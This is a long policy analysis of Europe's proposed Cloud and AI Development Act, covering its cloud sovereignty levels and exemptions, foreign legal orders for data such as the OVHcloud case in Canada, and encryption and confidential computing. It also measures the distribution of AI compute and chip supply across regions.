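A provider applies for recognition to the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. For levels 2 to 4, it must first pay for an independent audit. The national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states then have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, an objecting authority can ask the Commission for a binding decision. Recognition then applies across the EU, which would spare providers from separate national schemes. The audit must be reviewed every year.

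COM(2026) 502 requires member states to assess the risks, and EU institutions to do so for their own services, so the government would usually tell a hospital or town council its level. This differs from Mondaq's report that every public body would have to assess its own risks before buying. Each member state has a year from the law's entry into force to identify the public activities that matter for "public order", and must repeat the assessment every two years. The assessment covers health, energy, transport and other sectors listed in EU cybersecurity law, as well as defence, policing, borders and justice. For each activity, the state chooses level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data are and what harm foreign access or an interruption would do. The Commission sets the method and can impose a different level if it finds the state's choice inadequate.

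Public bodies whose activities matter for public order could buy only cloud services at sovereignty levels 2 to 4, and all other public bodies would need level 1. If an assessment required a public body to change providers, the body would have at most 12 months to do so.

The Commission expects that most public services will not need levels 3 and 4. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1%. The bill does not set a share for any level, so the actual figures will depend on 27 national assessments. Governments that distrust US providers could assign level 3 widely, while others might use level 2 for almost everything.

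A buyer can escape these duties in exceptional cases, under Article 30(4), if it can justify one of three grounds:

- no recognised service can supply what it needs, and no adequate or comparable alternative exists;
- a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids or bidders;
- compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

With the exemption, the rule threatens access to frontier AI much less than a flat ban would. The exemption also weakens the protection the rule is meant to provide, because buyers are most likely to need an exemption where Europe depends most on foreign suppliers.

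Article 18 gives foreign-owned providers a way to qualify for level 3. The Commission can approve a country that meets six conditions. The country must protect personal data adequately and keep its cloud market and public contracts open to European companies. It must also have no measures that would let it demand data in conflict with EU rules, force a provider to interrupt services or apply foreign sanctions, or hold back state-of-the-art technology. The Commission can withdraw its approval if the country stops meeting these conditions.

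The United States would struggle to qualify. The CLOUD Act already raises doubts about access to data, and the June order to Anthropic was an attempt to withhold state-of-the-art technology from foreigners, whether or not US law permitted it. Washington could press for approval in trade negotiations. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the bill, and they seem more likely to qualify, although the bill names no country.

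Private companies don't have to buy cloud services at any particular sovereignty level. Those in critical sectors may carry out similar assessments, and the Commission expects some to copy the public sector's requirements. But under Article 31(3), the Commission could require companies in highly critical sectors to assess their dependence and take measures to reduce the risk. It could do so only in specific, justified circumstances and after consulting member states, through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. A bank or power company planning a ten-year cloud contract should allow for the possibility of such a requirement.

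### An example: patient records and an AI assistant

Suppose a health ministry keeps its national patient-records system on a US-owned cloud and wants to add an AI assistant. Health is one of the listed sectors, so the government has to consider both the records system and the assistant in its risk assessment.

The records contain sensitive data about almost everyone in the country, and an interruption would delay treatment. Level 2 would let the ministry keep its provider if the provider could pass the audit. Level 3 would force the ministry to move to a company under European control within 12 months, unless the Commission had approved the United States. A government that worries about US access to the data would probably choose level 3. Level 4 would also protect the system against the loss of foreign software, but it would leave fewer bidders. The Commission regards even level 3 as necessary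 only in specific cases.

The right level for the assistant depends on the information it handles. If it only drafts routine letters and answers questions about published guidelines, the government could reasonably decide that it has no bearing on public order. Level 1 would then be enough, and the ministry could use a US frontier model hosted in a European data centre. It could also use one hosted in the United States if the provider had an establishment in the EU and the ministry explicitly asked for US hosting, because the buyer's instructions override the location rules at level 1.

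An AI assistant that summarises patient records handles the same data as the records system and should normally have the same sovereignty level. If that is level 3, a European-controlled cloud company has to run the service. The company could use an open-weight model or one licensed from Mistral. To use a US frontier model, it would need the maker's permission to run the weights on its own servers, or a technical arrangement that satisfied the auditor.

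The ministry might instead claim that no recognised service is adequate. It could not just name its preferred US model in the tender, because the exemption does not apply if the buyer has artificially narrowed its requirements. It would have a better case if, for example, a clinical test showed that the recognised services missed dangerous drug interactions that the US model caught. The bill does not define "adequate", so public bodies' access to frontier AI for sensitive work would depend heavily on how ministries and the courts that hear losing bidders' complaints interpret the word.

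A ministry can avoid some of this difficulty by separating the two systems. If software inside the records system removes patients' identities and passes on only the text that the assistant needs, the government may be able to justify a lower sovereignty level for the assistant. It would have to check that nobody could identify patients from the remaining text, which is difficult with detailed medical histories.

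### The bill in late 2026

CADA is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the same text, and either can demand changes to the levels.

The main political objection concerns trade. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several European organisations support the bill, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised many of its trading partners access to its public contracts. The Commission relies on an exception in that agreement for measures necessary to protect public order, which is why the phrase "public order" appears throughout the bill. This defence is fairly strong for police databases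 and military logistics. It would be weaker if governments assigned level 3 to ordinary office software, so the trade rules may limit how widely governments can apply the stricter levels.

Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) proposes some technical amendments. Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, wants a structured process for reviewing the criteria and the audit evidence. The bill already requires the Commission to review both at least every 18 months, and lets it change them by delegated act. A provider that qualifies for level 3 one year might therefore fail later without any change in its ownership or technology. Eurosmart also wants more reporting on how public bodies buy cloud services and which levels they use, which would help show whether governments apply the rules consistently and how often they use exemptions.

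Opponents can also point to the bill's difficult preparation. According to *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative second opinion. The Commission resubmitted its analysis on 30 April. On 8 May, less than four weeks before the Commission published the bill, the Board gave a positive opinion but asked for further improvements.

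Even a quick agreement would bring no immediate protection. If Parliament and the Council had adopted the text in December 2026, most of its rules would have applied from early 2028, which would also have been the deadline for governments to finish their first risk assessments. A ministry that had to change provider could have taken until early 2029. Until the law applies, public buyers have to rely on national certificates such as SecNumCloud, the Commission's SEAL scale if they choose to adopt it, and any contract terms they can negotiate.

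## Which threats a sovereignty certificate stops

A buyer can judge any of these certificates, existing or proposed, by checking whether a certified service would withstand each threat. Foreign authorities can order a cloud company to hand over data, make a parent company shut down its European subsidiary, sanction a European organisation, or cut off the supply of an AI model or the chips that run it. European ownership helps most against a shutdown through a parent company and does almost nothing against the loss of an AI model.

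### US orders for data held in Europe

US authorities have two main legal routes to data that a cloud company stores in Europe. One is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 and which applies to criminal investigations. It settled a dispute over whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. A provider under US jurisdiction must produce any data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored, so moving the servers to Europe makes no difference. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, and the provider can challenge it. The act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States.

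Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) serves the intelligence agencies, which do not have to suspect anyone of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, but did not approve targets individually. The government could then direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Section 702 was one of the main reasons the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, ending an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

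Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day of the order to Anthropic, because Congress had not renewed it. The surveillance has continued because directives already issued stay in force until they expire, and the court can hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing in November to renew the law before then. Without a renewal, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would help European companies and private citizens more than ministries, since a foreign government is itself a foreign power.

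Microsoft has acknowledged that these laws could oblige it to hand over European customers' data. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked about data that Microsoft handles for UGAP, the central body that buys for schools, town halls and other local services, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement, but added that this had never happened. The French news site ActuIA quotes Microsoft's testimony: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

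Any US cloud company would have had to give the same answer. The testimony is good evidence that a European data centre does not by itself keep data from US authorities, so a level 1 service under CADA would offer little protection. The bill addresses this risk only from level 2 upwards. Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen has conceded that US firms will find the top levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

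### A Canadian order to a French company

European ownership does not fully protect a cloud company from foreign court orders. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give the federal police account records linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police were conducting a national security investigation, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian privacy lawyer's commentary on the case. They wanted to know who the customers were and when they had connected, but did not ask for the contents of any communications.

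OVH replied that French law forbade it to comply. A 1968 blocking statute, which France strengthened in 2022, prohibits French companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities outside official channels. Offenders face up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry confirmed twice in writing that handing the data directly to the police would be illegal. France also offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada, and OVH had already preserved the data for that purpose.

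Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order on 25 September 2025. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because OVH runs data centres there and the group presents itself on its website as one global business. She accepted that the blocking statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, since France rarely enforces it. In her view, the treaty was optional and the police could choose the faster route.

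privacylawyer.ca argues that she misread the main precedent. In that 2018 case the website Craigslist had already told the police that it would obey a Canadian order, whereas OVH's parent company had rejected the court's jurisdiction from the start. The commentary also objects that Canada's parliament never expressly gave these orders force abroad. A pending Canadian bill, C-22, might partly fill that gap. According to the law professor Michael Geist, it would let courts authorise the police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms.

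In late October 2025, OVH asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the decision. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canadian authorities had criminally charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice, and that it plans to contest the charges. The announcement gives no result for the review.

*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, ICLE's brief on the published bill, cites the case as proof that EU ownership does not stop a foreign order. The order was issued, but OVH had apparently still not handed over the data more than two years later. Being based in France gave OVH a reason to refuse and official support. A US company that received a warrant from a US court would not have had its government's support and could hardly have held out so long. OVH was exposed to pressure because it did business in Canada, and a provider with no customers or property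 there could probably have ignored the court.

None of CADA's levels requires a provider to give up its foreign business, though the bill calls for effective separation between a European parent and its subsidiaries outside the EU. That separation would not have been enough in Ontario, where, according to court documents that heise online obtained, the Canadian subsidiary already had no technical access to its parent's European data.

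### What encryption can protect

Some technical measures protect data no matter who owns the cloud provider. If a customer encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the key on its own equipment, the provider can give a court only ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. Ordinary cloud encryption protects much less against a court order, because the provider usually manages the keys and can decrypt the files when required.

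The Commission's impact assessment for CADA, which ICLE quotes, recommends "cannot comply" designs that leave a provider unable to obey a foreign demand. But the bill leaves the details to EUCS, a cybersecurity scheme that the EU has not adopted. In the draft scheme, only the "high" grade requires, without exceptions, that the customer alone know the encryption keys, and CADA requires that grade only at level 4. A European-owned company with European staff might therefore still hold the keys to every file a hospital keeps on its level 3 service.

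ICLE thinks this is the wrong way round, and it has a good case on stored data. Requiring customer-held keys at level 2 would probably cost less than replacing a provider's owners, and would do more to stop a court order from exposing patient files. But ICLE's main example does not support the point well, because the police in Ontario wanted account records, which a provider has to be able to read to run the service and send bills. Customer-held keys would not have hidden those records. The provider could only have limited what the police obtained by keeping fewer records or deleting them sooner.

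Encryption also stops a cloud from processing the files. This hardly matters for backups and archives, but it matters a great deal for AI because a model can't answer an encrypted question. The server first has to decrypt the question into memory, where whoever controls the machine may be able to read it.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement of what software is running inside, using a secret key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. The customer's software sends the data only if the signature is valid and the statement matches the software it expects. A hospital could in principle use this to run patient records through a model on another company's server without having to trust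 that company.

It would still have to trust the chip's maker, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American companies. Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections after getting physical access to a machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, the team extracted the secret keys used to sign statements from Intel's protected environments. With those keys it could forge a statement that a workload was running on a protected Nvidia GPU when it was not. On AMD's chips, it extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside the protected area. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

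According to ICLE, neither CADA's criteria nor the draft cybersecurity scheme requires confidential computing, so even a level 4 service could process sensitive data without it. ICLE treats technical protection as a better alternative to ownership rules, but here the two work well together. An attacker has to reach the machine, and the company that runs the data centre is most likely to have that access. A foreign government can put much less pressure on a European company with no foreign parent than on a subsidiary of a company from its own country.

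A spy on the provider's staff does not need a court order. CADA addresses this risk at levels 3 and 4 by requiring EU citizenship, but it requires a security clearance only for people who handle classified information. ICLE would require vetting instead, and would accept clearances from allied countries. It notes that the Court of Justice ruled against Malta in 2025 for selling citizenship, so an EU passport is weak evidence of its holder's loyalty. Vetting does seem to protect better against spies, but a citizenship requirement also addresses a risk that ICLE does not discuss. US sanctions bind US citizens wherever they live, so a provider that relied on American engineers in Frankfurt could lose their help in a dispute with Washington.

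### Orders to a foreign parent company

Ownership rules are most useful when a foreign government wants to stop a service. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, supplies its software and controls some of its administrator accounts. The government can order the parent to use any of these powers, and the subsidiary's local staff may have no practical way to keep the service running. At level 3 the provider has no foreign parent, unless the Commission has approved the parent's country. Even ICLE calls this scenario the bill's strongest case for sovereign control, though it considers the scenario narrow.

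Level 2 tries to achieve something similar while the foreign parent keeps its shares. An auditor can test whether the provider has blocked remote functions that could disrupt the service. It is harder to be sure that managers in Europe would defy a parent that can replace them, or that they could run a complicated cloud for months without the parent's engineers.

A joint venture such as S3NS is in a better position because Google cannot order it to shut down. If Washington made Google stop sending updates, the service would keep running at first but become less secure as hackers found unpatched flaws. A government would have some time to move its systems, which an immediate shutdown would not allow.

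### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can cut off one customer while everyone else keeps the service. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor, was the first official listed. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. His British bank accounts were also frozen.

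Microsoft gave a different version. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Khan lost his Microsoft services in both versions, but they differ on Microsoft's role, and the company's statement leaves unclear who closed his account. Either way, US law led to an official at an institution in the Netherlands losing a tool he used for work. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

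A European-owned email service would probably have kept Khan's account open, as Proton did. US sanctions directly bind US companies and citizens, and a company without a US parent has no general duty to follow them. CADA would also require providers at levels 2 and above to be able to ignore foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law.

The bank accounts show the limits of this protection. British banks have no US parent, but they need access to dollars and US banks, and Washington can sanction foreigners who help people on its sanctions list. European cloud companies are similarly exposed. ICLE notes that the US government could cut one off from dollar payments or pressure its suppliers and customers. A provider that buys Nvidia chips and borrows from international banks might decide that one controversial customer is not worth the risk. A certificate can require the provider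 to prepare for that pressure, but it cannot make a bank or chip supplier keep doing business with the provider.

### Lost models and refused chips

No certificate level would have kept Fable 5 available in June, since the order went to the company that held the weights. ICLE argues that level 4 would at least have caught the risk in advance, because it rules out software whose long-term continuity a foreign state can materially influence. ICLE probably reads too much into the bill, whose definition of a cloud service leaves out the AI model. Even on ICLE's reading, the certificate would protect the buyer from losing the best US models only by barring their use from the start, and it could not make anyone supply a model.

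This can still be a sensible choice for some systems. An emergency call centre might do better with a weaker model it can always run than with an excellent one that may become unavailable overnight. But for a team defending a power grid against AI-assisted hackers, going without the best model could be the greater danger. The level does not help a buyer tell these cases apart.

A refusal to sell chips would take effect more slowly. The accelerators already in a data centre would keep running, and the provider would face a shortage when it needed to replace them or add more. CADA's criteria exclude hardware, so a certified provider would be no better protected than an uncertified one.

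### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the levels can answer that partial protection is worth having. ICLE's standard for independence requires a provider to be safe from foreign pressure on its banks, its suppliers and even its employees when they travel, and ICLE concludes that hardly any provider could meet it. But a ministry has to choose between the providers that exist. A US-owned cloud company depends on most of the same chips and banks as a European one, and the US government can also give it direct orders. Choosing the European company removes that danger, even if the others remain.

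The OVH case also shows that European control serves to put foreign data requests through local legal review. France was willing to give Canada the data but wanted the request to go through the French legal system first, which OVH says would have taken only weeks. This review would slightly delay a foreign investigator with a good case, but it would give a French authority the chance to block an improper request.

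Most government computing also has little to do with frontier AI. Payroll, email, land registers and tax records run on ordinary servers, and European companies can already host much of this work. Mondaq reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of public-sector workloads fall under level 1, around a fifth under level 2 and roughly 1% under level 4, which leaves a little under a tenth for level 3. If those figures hold, the rules that exclude most US providers would apply to a small share of public computing, and only part of that share would need the best models.

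The figures may not hold. ICLE expects European cloud companies to lobby for stricter levels, which would enlarge their protected market, and the Commission could overrule governments that chose lower ones. Ministries are also adding AI to ordinary office systems, so work that needs no frontier model today may benefit from one in a few years. The defenders' argument is strong for the systems governments run now but weaker for contracts that will last a decade.

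The two sides disagree least about the bill's continuity rules. Providers at the higher levels need a migration plan for foreign software and a way to switch to "minimal viable functionality". For a hospital, that might mean doctors can still look up allergies and prescriptions while the rest of the system is down. These measures help after a technical failure or a bankruptcy as well as in a political dispute.

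ICLE replies that migration plans work just as well for a US-owned provider, and that pushing critical systems onto a few European companies could make a single failure more damaging. Both points are fair, but they mostly support requiring migration plans at level 1 too and spreading important work over several providers. An auditor also learns little about whether a plan works by reading it. A public body should test its plan by restoring a recent copy of its data with a second provider and running the service there for a day.

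No single measure covers every threat, so a public body with sensitive records would usually need several.

| Threat | European ownership and control | Technical measures | Migration plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign order for stored files | Helps, but less if the provider does business in that country | Customer-held keys keep the files unreadable | No help |
| Foreign order for account records | Helps, with the same limit | Keys do not help; keeping fewer records does | No help |
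| Foreign order for data that a model is processing | Helps, with the same limit | Confidential computing helps unless someone tampers with the machine | No help |
| Spy on the provider's staff | Little help without vetting | Keys and limits on staff access help | No help |
| Foreign parent told to stop the service | Removes the threat | Blocks on remote interference help | Shortens the interruption |
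| Sanctions on the customer | Helps, unless the provider fears sanctions itself | No help | Helps if another provider will take the customer |
| Withdrawal of an AI model | No help | No help, unless the provider or customer holds the weights | Helps if the buyer has tested another model |
| Refusal to supply chips | No help | No help | Little help, since other providers need the same chips |

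## Who controls the compute inside a region

A certificate covers one provider's service. To judge a whole region, we also need to know how much AI compute it has and who controls it. For example, a data centre outside Frankfurt can belong to a company in Seattle and run on chips designed in California. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore count a country's compute in three ways: by where the data centres are, by the nationality of the companies that own them, and by the nationality of the companies that supply their accelerators.

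The three counts differ because companies rarely keep all their work in their home country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find the same pattern across the wider AI industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. They warn that neither the nationality of companies nor the location of activity is enough to give a government control.

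Each count corresponds to a different kind of power. The host state has power over the site, because its police can enter the building and its authorities decide on permits and electricity. The operator has day-to-day control, because it holds the administrator accounts, chooses the customers and can stop a service in minutes. Its home government can order it to use that control abroad. The chip supplier's power mostly affects the future, since Nvidia or the US government can withhold new chips, spare parts and support.

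### Europe hosts more AI sites than it runs

Hawkins and colleagues studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market: three American, three Chinese and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They counted cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI accelerators, mostly from Nvidia. The EU had 27 of the 132, the United States 26 and China 22.

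US companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The European total was this low even though the EU hosted slightly more of the regions than the United States.

The census gives every region the same weight, however many accelerators it contains. It also leaves out smaller companies, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, so it misses Outscale, which hosts the French civil service's AI assistant. The researchers do not recommend one count over the others, because the right one depends on what a government wants. Local data centres can make the supply of compute more secure, for example, but they use land, water and electricity.

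### How much compute Europe has

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate how much compute each country has. Its October 2026 estimate, given in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Matching figures in the EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) put the EU at 5.1%, Japan at 1.6% and the United Kingdom at 1.2%. The EU has only about a twentieth of the compute, although it had about a fifth of the AI regions in the Oxford census.

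The US lead is growing. A Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the US share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share looks lower than the 15% that Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave it in May 2025, probably because the methods differ and not because China has lost ground. The earlier estimate covered large clusters and did not use customs records.

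Europe has far more data-centre capacity than its share of AI chips would suggest. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute put the EU's data-centre capacity at 12 gigawatts, nearly a third of the 39 gigawatts in the United States. But the EU has only 7% of the US total in AI chips. Most European data centres evidently do ordinary computing, so anyone who counts buildings or megawatts will greatly overestimate how much AI a European country could run.

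Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% located in the United States is a coincidence, because some of the five companies' chips are abroad and other companies also own chips in the country.

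Chip owners also don't always use all their chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its compute between its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. None of the three counts shows who uses the compute. A large cluster in Finland adds to Europe's total even if an American company has booked all of it to serve users in Texas. A government that wants to know how much compute its hospitals and companies could use in a shortage would have to ask operators how much capacity is free and who has priority.

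European companies' share of Europe's overall cloud market has also fallen, from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% more recently, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research company. Their sales grew over that time, but the market grew much faster. These figures cover all cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so they are a poor guide to who has accelerators. They matter because cloud companies pay for new data centres largely out of their earnings, and the US companies now earn far more in Europe than their European competitors do.

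Europe controls almost none of its compute if control is measured by who supplies the chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A European company that replaced Nvidia's chips with Google's would still depend on US export law. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, James Landay says that few of the smaller non-US companies selling "sovereign" AI are fully domestic and most rely on Nvidia chips, US cloud partners or foreign models.

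### US companies in other countries' data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to count data-centre projects by operator. It covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of them, and those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the US share was 27% by number and 56% by investment.

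To find the projects, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries in mid-2024. They followed up with ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

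The study measures announced investment instead of compute because few projects disclose how many GPUs they have. It assumes that a data centre that costs twice as much has twice the compute, and acknowledges that this ignores bulk discounts and differences in building costs between countries. A bigger problem for assessing frontier AI is that a billion euros spent on accelerators buys far more AI compute than a billion spent on ordinary servers. The 56% figure for AI projects is therefore more relevant, though it relies on how press reports described each project.

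Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, partly because many projects were still at the planning stage. US companies accounted for about 75% of the rest. Local companies accounted for only 11% of the total investment, and companies from third countries for almost none. China publishes little about its data centres, so the Chinese share of 5% is probably too low. The wording of the search, which referred to "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, may also have affected the sample. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the recent boom in construction.

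Richardson and colleagues see these operators as a second way for the US government to regulate AI abroad, alongside export controls on chips. Export controls mainly affect future sales, whereas an operator can enforce rules on compute already running. For instance, it could record who uses large clusters or check that an AI company is keeping its promises. The researchers expect that the US would usually have to negotiate with host countries before using operators this way.

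One estimate is that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's compute. That is the 54% of capacity on US soil, according to Synergy, plus 48% of the remaining 46%. But Synergy's figure covers all hyperscale data centres, and AI compute is more concentrated. Using Epoch's 72% for the United States, leaving out China's 10%, and applying the 56% for AI projects to the other 18% gives about 82%. This is also rough, but it suggests that 76% is more likely to be too low for AI than too high.

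Building data centres at home does not guarantee a host country control over them. Still, Richardson and colleagues do not conclude that governments should always avoid foreign operators. A government may reasonably prefer a fast AI cluster run by a US company to a slower one run locally, and about 12% of the projects in their data ran into serious trouble such as delays or cancellation. Governments that accept a foreign operator should decide in advance how much effort they would put into a legal dispute with its home country.

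The study measures possible legal claims, and a claim does not always lead to control. Richardson and colleagues write that the outcome depends on a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's willingness to cooperate, and any agreement between the countries.

### An example: a US-run data centre in Germany

If a US cloud company runs an AI data centre near Frankfurt on Nvidia chips, the data centre counts towards Germany's total compute when compute is grouped by location, and towards the US total when it is grouped by operator or chip supplier.

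| | Within days | Over months or years | Beyond its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The German government | Get a court order to search the site or seize evidence | Refuse permission to expand, or pass a law to take the site over | Make engineers in the United States keep the service running, or make Nvidia sell it chips |
| The US government | Order the operator to hand over data or drop a customer | Refuse export licences for new chips | Enter the building or remove the machines |
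| The operator | Close accounts or stop the service | Move work to other countries, or stop upgrading the site | Keep the machines if Germany lawfully takes them |

Germany's most drastic option would be to take over the site, and it has done something similar before. In September 2022 the federal government put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, under the control of a state agency to protect the fuel supply. It did so under an energy security law, so it would probably need a new law to take over a data centre.

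A takeover would not preserve the AI service, because the operator could lock the administrator accounts and delete encryption keys from abroad, making customers' files and any US model on the servers unusable. The accelerators would remain, and German engineers could wipe the machines and install an open-weight model, perhaps within weeks if they already had experience with similar hardware. The site would then be a useful emergency reserve, but Germany would struggle to replace broken chips and would deter other foreign investors.

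The US government can act much faster because it only needs the operator to obey. Its November 2026 rule on chips that serve Chinese companies already affects whom a data centre in Germany may supply. A US order to hand over personal data could force the operator to break either US or EU law, since EU data protection law restricts transfers that rest only on a foreign court's order. The operator would have strong reasons to obey Washington, because its headquarters, its executives and most of its business are in the United States.

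Replacing the operator with a German company would remove that direct route. ITPro mentions one such project, a "sovereign" AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom is building with Nvidia. The US government could not give Deutsche Telekom orders as it could a US company, but it could still restrict the company's chips. It could also apply pressure through Deutsche Telekom's US business, because the company owns most of T-Mobile US and earns more in the United States than in Germany. A smaller German operator with no US business would be harder to pressure, but it might also find it harder to pay for a large cluster.

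### How well European companies run AI clusters

How much a buyer gives up by choosing a European operator depends partly on the quality of its service. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ranking, which grades operators from Platinum through Gold, Silver and Bronze to "Not Recommended", is a useful if incomplete guide. ICLE used version 2.1, from April 2026. SemiAnalysis has revised the ranking more than once since it first appeared in 2025, so buyers should check the current grades.

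Scaleway, part of the French Iliad group, was the only winner of the Commission's sovereign-cloud tender to be rated in the top three tiers. It got Silver, as did Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Only CoreWeave, a US company, got Platinum, and Gold included Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Scaleway had also reached SEAL-3 in the tender. Its results show that a company can meet strict legal criteria and run AI clusters about as well as some of the largest US providers, which weakens ICLE's case that Europe has to choose between the two. But Scaleway is one company, and a good grade does not mean it has enough chips to replace Amazon or Google.

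Most other well-known European companies got poor ratings. SemiAnalysis put OVHcloud and Hetzner in its "Not Recommended" tier after its tests found specific problems. It put Mistral in the same tier because it either could not test Mistral's capacity properly or found that outsiders could not rent it, so that rating is not evidence that Mistral runs its machines badly.

The other three winners are not in the top tiers, but that is weak evidence about whether they suited a tender for ordinary managed platforms. The ranking would be much more relevant if the Commission were buying capacity to train a large model or serve one to millions of people.

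ICLE also looks at companies that run models for customers. It uses data from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that compares more than 500 such services on speed, price and quality, and finds only two serious EU providers, Scaleway and Nebius. ICLE accepts that this matters little to a user with a small open-weight model on one server with eight GPUs. A town council that wants an assistant for a few hundred staff may need little more than that. The council could learn more from testing each bidder for a week, with its own documents and usual number of users, than from either ranking.

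## Chips and memory: who gets them and who decides

Accelerators age quickly, so a region that wants to run frontier AI on its own hardware has to keep buying new ones. At the end of 2026, a European government or company with ample money and a legal mandate could probably equip a medium-sized cluster within one or two years. The delivery date would depend on contracts among a few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and the US government could block the sale altogether.

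### From design to data centre

Designing a new accelerator usually takes two years or more. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's accelerators, but none of them owns a factory that makes the chips. Europe also has chip designers, and they depend on the same outside factories. The French company SiPearl designed its Rhea1 processor so that European supercomputers would rely less on American processors, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also comes from Asia.

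TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, prints the designs onto wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Each wafer fits about 60 of the largest AI chips, some of which turn out defective. Most new accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometre process (the number names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at that level. Only Samsung and Intel come close technically. Rißka writes in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that Samsung missed its chance to expand and Intel postponed its own plans, so neither can make up for a shortfall at TSMC.

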